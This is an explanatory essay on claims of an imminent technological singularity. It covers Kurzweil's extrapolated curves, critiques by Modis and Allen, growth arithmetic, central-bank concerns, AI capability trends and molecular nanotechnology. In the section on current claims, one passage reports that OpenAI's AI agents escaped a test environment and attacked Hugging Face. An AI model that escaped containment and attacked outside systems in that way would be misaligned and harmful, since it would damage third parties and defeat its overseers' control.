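# Claims of an imminent technological singularity, and why economists and central bankers doubt them

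## What a technological singularity is and who says it is near

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology improves itself so fast that nobody can predict life afterwards from life before. Most people who expect one think it will come from artificial intelligence (AI), because once machines do the research that produces better machines, progress will no longer have to wait for human researchers. The idea is about sixty years old. In 2025 and 2026 it spread from futurist books to the public statements of people who run AI companies, some of whom also forecast faster economic growth than any rich country has ever sustained. Most economists and central bankers doubt the timing and size of that economic effect, though many accept that AI is advancing very fast.

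### From Good to Kurzweil

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaking colleague of Alan Turing, set out the core of the argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. The explosion depends on each improvement being about as easy to find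 as the one before, which Good did not show.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity" with his 1993 paper *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or the equations stop giving answers. Vinge predicted the creation of intelligence greater than human, whether through a single computer, a large network, a close link between people and machines, or biological improvement of the brain. "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030," he wrote, giving a period that has not yet ended. He expected runaway change to follow almost at once, so he placed the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the singularity at practically the same date.

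The American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that technological change would become "so rapid, its impact so deep, that human life will be irreversibly transformed" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, 2026). He predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026). Kurzweil chose 2045 because he calculated, by extrapolating trends in computing power, that the machine intelligence built that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

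Kurzweil expected three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), to lead to a singularity in 2045. The genetics revolution treats biology as information. People would learn to read and rewrite the instructions in cells, and so stop diseases and slow ageing. A body made of proteins would still have limits, which Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to overcome. By nanotechnology he meant building materials and machines molecule by molecule, including robots the size of blood cells that would repair tissue and connect the brain to computers. Robotics was his label for AI of human level and above, with or without a mechanical body. He thought it the most important of the three because a greater intelligence could solve whatever problems remained in the other two. The revolutions overlap because each supplies tools to the others. For example, faster computers read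 genomes, and nanotechnology builds faster computers. Most of the recent claims rest mainly on AI and robots, with genetics and nanotechnology in the background as fields that AI would speed up.

### One word, three claims

In 2026, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both announced that the singularity had arrived. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that nobody even knows what the word means. He has a point, since people use it for at least three claims that need different evidence and can be true or false independently of each other.

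In Good's intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, and each round of improvement is faster or larger than the last. AI can help AI research without causing such an explosion. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four things that could happen once AI takes over part of the work of building AI: a singularity, a steeper rate of progress, a single jump after which the old rate returns, or no visible change, because the extra help only keeps the existing trend going as improvements get harder to find. Only the first would be an intelligence explosion, and the post leaves open which will happen.

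In one sense, the singularity is a limit on what humans can predict. On this view, minds much cleverer than ours will do things we cannot foresee, just as an outside observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. Vinge stressed this meaning, and the phrase "event horizon" in recent statements comes from the same comparison. Anyone who holds this view cannot consistently forecast how fast output will grow after the singularity.

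An economic singularity is a state in which the growth rate of output keeps rising. An economy that grows by a steady 30 per cent a year doubles at equal intervals and becomes enormous, but its output never becomes infinite. If the first doubling instead takes 20 years, the next 10, the next 5, and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years, so output mathematically becomes infinite at a fixed date. No real economy could reach that point, because some physical resource would run out first, but an economy might follow this path for a while.

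Economists who study the possibility mostly use a growth threshold instead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defined "explosive growth" in a report as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), then at the research group Epoch AI, asked whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution once did, and judged it plausible for AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. In their mechanism, firms can copy AI workers as they now build machines, so the workforce grows with the economy even if no machine redesigns itself.

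So it is conceivable that either explosive growth or an intelligence explosion could happen without the other. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas describe something close to an intelligence explosion without explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but call growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year a much more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than anything above 10 per cent.

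### Output, productivity and the arithmetic of growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. "Final" means that statisticians count a loaf of bread but don't separately count the flour the baker bought to make it. Growth figures nearly always refer to real GDP, which removes the effect of rising prices. Because GDP is built from prices, it records what buyers pay and not what a product can do, so a huge gain in capability can add little to it. Kurzweil has complained about this in a passage of his 2024 book that FAI quotes. The computer he used as a student cost about 3.1 million dollars in 1963 and added that much to measured activity, while a smartphone hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds a few hundred dollars.

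Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when workers get more equipment and also when they get better methods, and total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the methods. TFP growth is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. In symbols, with *a* for the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, usually about a third:

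growth of output = growth of TFP + *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour

Nobody measures TFP directly. Statisticians measure the other terms and attribute what remains to it.

The difference between TFP and labour productivity matters when comparing forecasts. Better methods make new equipment more profitable, so firms buy more of it, and in the long run labour productivity rises by 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as TFP, or about one and a half times. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, reports an OECD estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth over a decade. The same forecast expressed as labour productivity growth is 0.4 to 0.9 points a year.

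Most people have poor intuitions about compound growth. At a rate *g*, output after *n* years is (1 + *g*)ⁿ times what it was. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the annual growth rate required. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a great deal, and it takes 4.7 per cent a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich as it was at the start.

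| Growth a year | Years for output to double | Output after 15 years (today = 1) | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the recent US rate) | 35 | 1.35 | 1.8 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 | 2,600 |
| 100% | 1 | 33,000 | 1.1 billion |

The table assumes that the new rate starts tomorrow. If it starts later, growth must then be faster to reach the same output on time. For example, a country that grows at 2 per cent for five more years needs about 6.1 per cent in each of the next ten to double its output by year 15.

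A change in the level of output can be mistaken for a change in its growth rate. An invention that makes the whole economy 20 per cent more productive raises growth while firms adopt it. After that, output stays higher but growth returns to its earlier rate. To raise growth permanently, AI would have to speed up further inventions. Some forecasts include both effects. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in a 2023 paper that Cunningham summarises, combined an 18 per cent gain spread over ten years with a lasting extra percentage point of growth, which together nearly doubled output in 20 years.

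### The current claims

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Tesla and the AI company xAI, are the two prominent figures who use the word "singularity" and describe it as happening now.

Altman (2025) announced in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He called using present AI tools to build better ones a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that this is not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. He also named other self-reinforcing loops, in which profits pay for more data centres and robots build robots. He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that work in the physical world to arrive perhaps in 2027. But he also wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit", along a smooth exponential curve that looks steep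 ahead and flat behind, and that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He gave no figure for economic growth. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory and complains that it never defines "singularity". The charge of self-contradiction is fair on at least one point, since no date on a smooth exponential curve differs in kind from any other, and so none can mark an event horizon.

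Thirteen months later, Altman dropped the qualifications. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that he said on a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the agents were pursuing a task that humans had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's test is whether people have lost control of the machines, which adds another definition of the term to the many already in use.

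Musk repeatedly used the word in 2026. In January he said that "we have entered the technological singularity", and LaPresse (2026) reported that he described it as a point of no return "similar to an event horizon". Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of the year and would exist no later than 2027, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). Musk therefore placed the start of the singularity before the arrival of superhuman AI, which Vinge thought would cause it. Around the end of January, he described Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post to one another, as "just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). Electrek (2026), an electric-car news site critical of Musk, noted that he had predicted in 2024 that AI would match humans in all areas by 2025, then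 changed the date to 2026 when 2025 ended.

Musk's economic forecasts are more specific, but they are hard to reconcile. According to FAI, by early January 2026 he had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, or by mid-2027, and called triple-digit growth possible within about five years. On 2 September he told a G20 technology meeting that AI might enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 per cent, and a week later he wrote that AI and robots together would more than double it in less than ten years; NDTV Profit's *AI + Robots Equals To Over 100% Growth In Global Economy* (2026) covers both. The 20 to 30 per cent is a change in the economy's level, which spread over a decade comes to about 2 to 3 percentage points of growth a year. Doubling in ten years takes 7.2 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary for the whole world but is still well below double digits. On 18 September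 he posted, "My guess is that AI roughly doubles US GDP growth next year", from about 2 per cent to about 4, "maybe even more", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). This forecast is for a doubling of the growth rate rather than the economy, and the United States has had years of 4 per cent growth before without a singularity.

Other AI insiders give growth figures and mostly do not use the word "singularity". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, according to Moll and Imas. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put it at 10 to 20 per cent. He said that the computing power AI companies use was roughly tripling each year, but that the economy would not grow by 300 per cent, so spending on computing must eventually slow to the pace of everything else.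 This forecast of very fast but bounded growth is close to a denial of an economic singularity, and it falls short of the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth. Amodei also worried that growth might reach about 50 per cent in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it while the rest of the world carried on much as before.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, does reach the threshold. In *Situational Awareness*, an essay of June 2024, he wrote that the decade ahead could see growth of "30%/year and beyond". He prefers Good's term, and one chapter title includes "the Intelligence Explosion", according to Rose-Hulman's *Situational Awareness* (2024), a set of college lecture slides about the essay. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further in a post that Musk endorsed, advising readers to start "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of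 the 2030s". Moll and Imas take him to mean one doubling a year, which is annual growth of 100 per cent, though the words they quote give no frequency. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave no growth figure. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) urged people to plan for AI systems that may "eventually build themselves", which presents the intelligence explosion as a possibility.

These people see unreleased systems before anyone else does, so their reports on what AI can do deserve attention. They also have a financial stake in the outcome. Aschenbrenner, for example, founded an investment firm built around the arrival of human-level AI, according to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). And they may know what a model can do without knowing how fast a hospital or a building trade will change. Moll and Imas describe double-digit growth forecasts as common among AI insiders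 and cite Cunningham's collection as evidence. But the main table in his November 2025 draft consists largely of work by economists and official institutions, and only two of its fourteen entries are in double digits. Both come from models that assume or generate very wide automation, and Ege Erdil, lead author of the one that yields 30 per cent, has said that he does not expect that rate in the United States over the next ten years. The lowest entry, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, is 0.07 percentage points a year. The entries mix TFP, labour productivity and GDP, so they are not strictly comparable, though converting between the three would not close a gap of that size.

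### What a central bank has to do with it

A central bank sets a country's short-term interest rate and is typically required by law to keep inflation low. Congress has also told the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to pursue maximum employment. Both tasks require a view of potential output, the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The bank raises interest rates to slow borrowing when spending exceeds potential output and prices rise faster, and cuts them when spending falls short and people lose their jobs. Nobody can observe potential output, so the bank's staff estimate it, largely from trends in the workforce and in labour productivity. If AI raised the long-run growth rate from 2 per cent to 4 and the bank failed to notice, it would mistake healthy growth for overheating and stifle it. If the bank counted on a boom that did not come, it would keep rates too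 low and cause inflation. Faster long-run growth would probably also raise the neutral interest rate, the real rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy, because firms would want to borrow more and households that expected to be richer would save less. Kurzweil was already disagreeing with the Federal Reserve in 2001, when he wrote, in an essay that FAI quotes, that the economy "wants" to grow faster than the 3.5 per cent that the Federal Reserve then treated as a safe limit. In September 2026, two days before Musk guessed 4 per cent growth for 2027, the Federal Reserve published its policymakers' median projection for the same year, which The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) gives as 2.4 per cent.

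## Extrapolated curves of computing power and AI ability

Kurzweil got his two dates, 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity, by drawing a curve through past progress and extending it. He explained the method in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), four years before his best-known book. His "law" is that technological progress speeds up further progress. Engineers use each generation of tools to design the next, so the pace of improvement rises with the level already reached. People also spend more on a technology as it gets better and cheaper, which makes it improve faster still. Kurzweil considers technology a continuation of biological evolution and thinks both have always followed this pattern.

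### From the 1890 census to 2045

Kurzweil worked out how many calculations per second each of 49 well-known twentieth-century calculators and computers delivered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line. The points curved upwards, which meant that the growth rate was itself rising. He estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

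The machines belong to five technologies, which Kurzweil calls paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, telephone-style relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last. Kurzweil accepts that each paradigm follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, but he expects each plateau to push inventors towards the next paradigm. Because he plots calculations per dollar rather than, say, transistors per chip, he can join all five S-curves into a single rising line. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

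He also gives a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially and adds to the research, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, and the result is a "double exponential". The equation he fitted to his data has this form:

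calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Kurzweil's curve of computing power has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and a little over one year in 2000. The curve is finite at every date, as Kurzweil concedes, so it contains no singularity in the mathematical sense.

To turn computing power into a date for AI, he estimated the capacity of a brain: 100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections each, times 200 calculations a second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. According to his equation, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2023. If matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than he estimated, the date is only about nine years later, and if it takes a billion times more, about 24 years later. The date's low sensitivity to errors in the brain estimate is the most persuasive feature of the argument,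 but it depends on the curve continuing.

Kurzweil allowed the remaining years to 2029 for software. He granted that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for intelligence. He expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its design, though he also mentioned training neural networks to read documents. No equation in the 2001 essay gives a date for finishing this work, so 2029 is partly a judgement. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's ideas, quotes him as saying that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". He uses arithmetic for 2045. In the essay, he projected that $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains together by about 2049. A trillion dollars' worth of such machines would have a billion times that capacity, and he later defined the singularity by a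 factor of a billion.

A second kind of graph shows the time between milestones, from the origin of life through agriculture and printing to the computer. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades. Kurzweil concluded that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000 years, but he assumes that the doubling itself speeds up. This claim is much harder to check than the one about computers because nobody has defined a year of progress as a unit.

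### Modis on milestones and S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, collected the milestones that Kurzweil plotted, which gives him unusual standing as a critic. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how weak the data are. His 302 events came from fifteen timelines, only twelve of which were independent. One timeline arrived without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He also wondered whether recent events only seemed crowded because people remember the recent past better. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet. The graph also has a built-in bias. The gap after a milestone can be measured only if the next one has already happened, so recent milestones can only have short gaps.

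His main objection is that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve is the logistic, in which growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that remains:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the formula is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculates that the two differ by 15 per cent only when growth has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling. Total US oil production, for example, fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 and then diverged from it. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a good exponential fit how much growth is left. Modis adds that Kurzweil's "knee of the curve", the moment when growth seems to take off, is an artefact of the graph, since anyone can move it by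 changing the vertical scale.

Kurzweil answers that computing advances through a succession of paradigms, with a new S-curve beginning as the old one flattens. He also argues that the physical limits on computing are too far off to matter this century. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves usually adds up to one large S-curve, which also flattens. Neither can prove his case from the data so far, because the two views differ only about the future part of the curve.

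They make different predictions, however. Modis grouped his events into 28 major milestones, treated them all as equally important, and measured the change each one brought as inversely proportional to the wait for the next. An exponential curve fitted to these figures put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. Each gap was about half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have occurred by about 2023, which is a mathematical singularity. A logistic curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis judged that none of the five milestones predicted by the exponential had occurred, and considered his own logistic forecast confirmed.

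Modis (2025) revised his count in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, accepting the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet. That date is ten years earlier than his logistic forecast and fourteen years later than his exponential one. His revised curve puts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052. The new list has 128 events, 25 of which he obtained from ChatGPT and then checked. If one judgement about a recent event can move the next date by decades, the method can't settle whether a singularity is coming. But an exponential fitted to Kurzweil's own kind of data has already failed, which does count against him.

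Modis's predicted ceilings have not been accurate either. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 per cent of the population within ten years, though he allowed for a later wave of growth. By 2024 about two-thirds of the world's population was online, according to the International Telecommunication Union.

### Allen on brains and software

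Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the software step in a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) calls it the most thoughtful counter-argument he has seen. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen sees three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain without understanding it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He thought understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration of science, and he expected science to slow instead. He and Greaves called the obstacle the "complexity brake". The more researchers learn about neurons, the more variation they find, so each step gets harder, according to The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

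Kurzweil had answered this kind of objection ten years earlier by pointing to the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics said that at the existing speed it would take thousands of years, but sequencing sped up and the project finished slightly early. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because sequencing repeats the same operation billions of times and a faster machine can speed it up. Understanding what a neuron contributes to thought isn't a repeated operation, and Allen argued that it gets harder as the work advances.

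The argument mattered less than either of them expected, because companies built today's most capable AI systems without copying or understanding a brain. This approach was the third of Allen's routes. The systems are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with checkable answers. Allen was probably right about brain science and wrong to treat software as a reason to be confident that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. Kurzweil was right that large amounts of cheap computing would help produce the software, but it did so mostly through a method he had covered in a few sentences.

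### Kurzweil's record

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and rated 86 per cent of them entirely or essentially correct. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers assess the same predictions, and they rated fewer than half as true or even weakly true. Much of the difference comes from wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* gives the example of his forecast that computers would disappear by 2010, built into clothing and glasses. Taken literally, the forecast failed, but if Kurzweil meant that devices would get smaller and more popular, almost anyone could have predicted it. The article argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they are close to unfalsifiable, and that the clearest successes often lack originality.

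His forecasts about computers are easier to check because they contain numbers. He correctly predicted that progress would outlast the original form of Moore's law, but he expected the replacement to be nanotubes and three-dimensional molecular computing, as Long Now Foundation (2005) reports. AI companies still use silicon transistors, and much of the recent gain comes from chips designed for the arithmetic of neural networks. He also expected computing power to become affordable sooner than it did. Nvidia's fastest consumer graphics card in 2023 cost $1,599 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, so $1,000 bought a few hundred times less computing power than he estimated for the brain. Under his own model, that gap is a delay of less than nine years, and the delay is shorter still for the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use.

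The 2029 forecast looks far better now than it did when Allen wrote. Most people thought it absurd in 2001, but many AI researchers in 2026 consider it reasonable or even slow. However, 2029 has not come and no AI can do everything any human can do, so the forecast is not yet a success.

### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

The 2005 book contains no growth forecast of its own for the United States, and FAI found that it only repeats some World Bank figures for the world economy. Kurzweil's testable forecasts are in the 2001 essay, where he wrote that the growth rate would keep doubling about every decade, that recessions would be shallow and short, and that share prices should triple once investors understood exponential growth. He ridiculed official projections for the US pension system because they assumed growth of only 3.5 per cent a year for the next fifty years.

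Those projections now look too optimistic. According to FAI, annual US growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession of 2008 and 2009 was the deepest since the Great Depression. A rate of 3.5 per cent that doubled every decade would have passed 13 per cent by 2021. Kurzweil left the key paragraph out of later reprints of the essay, and in his 2024 book he conceded that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s.

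He attributes the shortfall to free digital services, whose value official statistics miss. He values the time that people spend on them at the minimum wage, as an estimate of what they give up. By this method, Facebook was worth about $287 billion to American users in 2020, and all social media more than $1 trillion a year. The missing value is probably real, but it is far too small to account for the shortfall. A trillion dollars is about 5 per cent of US output in 2019. If growth had followed his forecast from 2001, output in 2019 would have been about three and a half times its 2001 level. It was actually about one and a half times that level, so the shortfall is larger than the entire 2019 economy. FAI adds that, in practice, governments cannot tax a benefit that nobody pays for.

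The best-known claim about debt came from the economist Arnold Kling, who was considering what Kurzweil's ideas would mean for public finances. Kling wrote that the mountain of debt Americans feared "will seem like a molehill by 2040". He also wrote that if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its level at the time, the economy would have outpaced the cost of pensions and medical care. FAI gives $44,000 per person in 2005 and about $70,000 now, a ratio of 1.6, and even that seems too high because the two figures appear to use dollars of different years. The 2040 forecast could still come true, but the economy would have to grow several times over in fourteen years.

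### Time horizons

Most people who now argue from a curve use one that tracks what AI systems can do. The most influential comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI systems. From the results they calculate each system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. A system with a one-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, however long the system itself takes.

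METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, released in August 2025, one of 214 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in March METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20 per cent. This barely affects the trend, because the horizon has grown more than two-hundredfold in three years.

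The estimated speed of the trend depends on the starting year. METR's January data give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calculated 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter horizon at which the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. Small differences in doubling time lead to very different forecasts, as the table shows by extending each trend from 16 hours in March 2026.

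| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4.2 months | mid-2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | around the start of 2028 | end of 2029 |

Even the slowest row reaches a working year at the end of 2029, the year of Kurzweil's forecast. But METR can no longer check which row is right. Its May 2026 update warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its present tasks are too short. Longer tasks are expensive to build, since METR has to pay skilled people for days or weeks of work on each one. The tasks also have clear instructions and results that METR can score, whereas much paid work requires people to find out what a client wants or wait for a colleague's answer. The horizon also requires only an even chance of success, which is too low for most jobs. So a horizon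 of a month would not mean that the system could replace an employee for a month.

### One index and several broken benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because it doesn't depend on any one test, the index can still measure progress after models have solved the easier ones. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. Epoch's later data show a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was equivalent to about 16 points a year.

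The index shows one acceleration in 2024 and a fairly steady line since. If an intelligence explosion were already under way, we would expect the line to keep bending upwards, and it hasn't clearly done so. This is weak evidence against an explosion, though, because the scale of the index is arbitrary. Nobody knows whether the step from 150 to 160 is as large in practice as the step from 130 to 140.

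AI scores on single benchmarks have risen faster than the index might suggest. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch intended to be research-level. When it appeared in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch declared the set saturated. Epoch had replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the correction can't explain such a large increase.

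AI scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation designed as a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve. At its release in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent by late July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent on 3 September in the foundation's standard set-up. The foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the same model scored 99.9 per cent with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. The standard set-up gives the fair comparison between models, because results can depend heavily on the software around the model.

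Doubts about AI ability that rest on low scores from 2024 or 2025 are out of date. In July 2025 a sceptic had good evidence that AI could not do research-level mathematics, but the evidence now indicates that it can. High scores still need careful interpretation. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and reported in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. It also found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 difficult problems it examined had faulty tests that rejected correct answers, which lowers scores. These faults do not justify the old doubts, because the gains appear on too many different tests.

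### From a curve to a forecast

METR's data show that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has grown very quickly for several years. To extend that trend, a forecaster must assume that its causes will continue, and one of them is rising investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). If their investment kept growing at that rate for four more years, it would exceed $7 trillion a year, more than a fifth of what the United States now produces. Spending growth will almost certainly slow before then, and AI progress may slow with it unless better methods, possibly found by AI itself, make up the difference.

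Predicting output from Kurzweil's curve also requires an assumption about how computing affects output. Between 2001 and 2024 computing became enormously cheaper, roughly as he had predicted, but US growth did not rise. His defenders can reply that computers in those years only helped people with parts of their jobs, while future AI may do the whole job. That is a reasonable argument, but if the old relationship between computing and output no longer applies, forecasters cannot predict output growth by extending the computing curve. They need a theory of how an economy uses machines that can do human work.

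## Laboratory results in nanotechnology and genetics

Nanotechnology and genetics, the other two of Kurzweil's three revolutions, advance through experiments, so laboratory results are a better guide to their progress than growth in computing power. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003), Kurzweil predicted that by the 2020s people would be using molecular assembly to fight poverty, overcome disease and extend life.

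### Drexler's assembler

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the molecular assembler in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. An assembler is a proposed device that would hold reactive molecules and position them with atomic precision, so that they bond where its designer wants. Chemists normally mix enormous numbers of molecules and rely on random collisions. Drexler's alternative is called mechanosynthesis. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

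Even at that speed, one assembler would be useless for making ordinary objects. A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so a single arm that added a million atoms a second would need more than a trillion years. Finishing in an hour would require about 14 quadrillion arms. Drexler proposed having the machines build more machines. Starting from one arm, 54 doublings would produce enough.

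Self-replication is also why Drexler's supporters expected goods to become nearly free. *The Spiral of Capability*, from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, estimates that energy would cost about a dollar per kilogram of product and simple chemical ingredients tens of cents. The equipment would make its own replacements and need hardly any labour, so products could be "as inexpensive as potatoes". In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) likewise expected materials, at 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, to dominate the basic cost of production. Both estimates leave out design, regulation and distribution, which already make up much of the price of a medicine or a computer program.

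### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, asked in Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) how soon nanobots would arrive, and wrote, "The simple answer is never." A chemical bond depends on all the atoms nearby, so Smalley thought a robot assembling molecules would need a separate manipulator for each of those atoms. Because the manipulators are themselves made of atoms, he argued, they would not all fit into a reaction site about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also expected a moved atom to stick to its manipulator, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem. Hal Finney (2001) posted the article's main passages to a mailing list.

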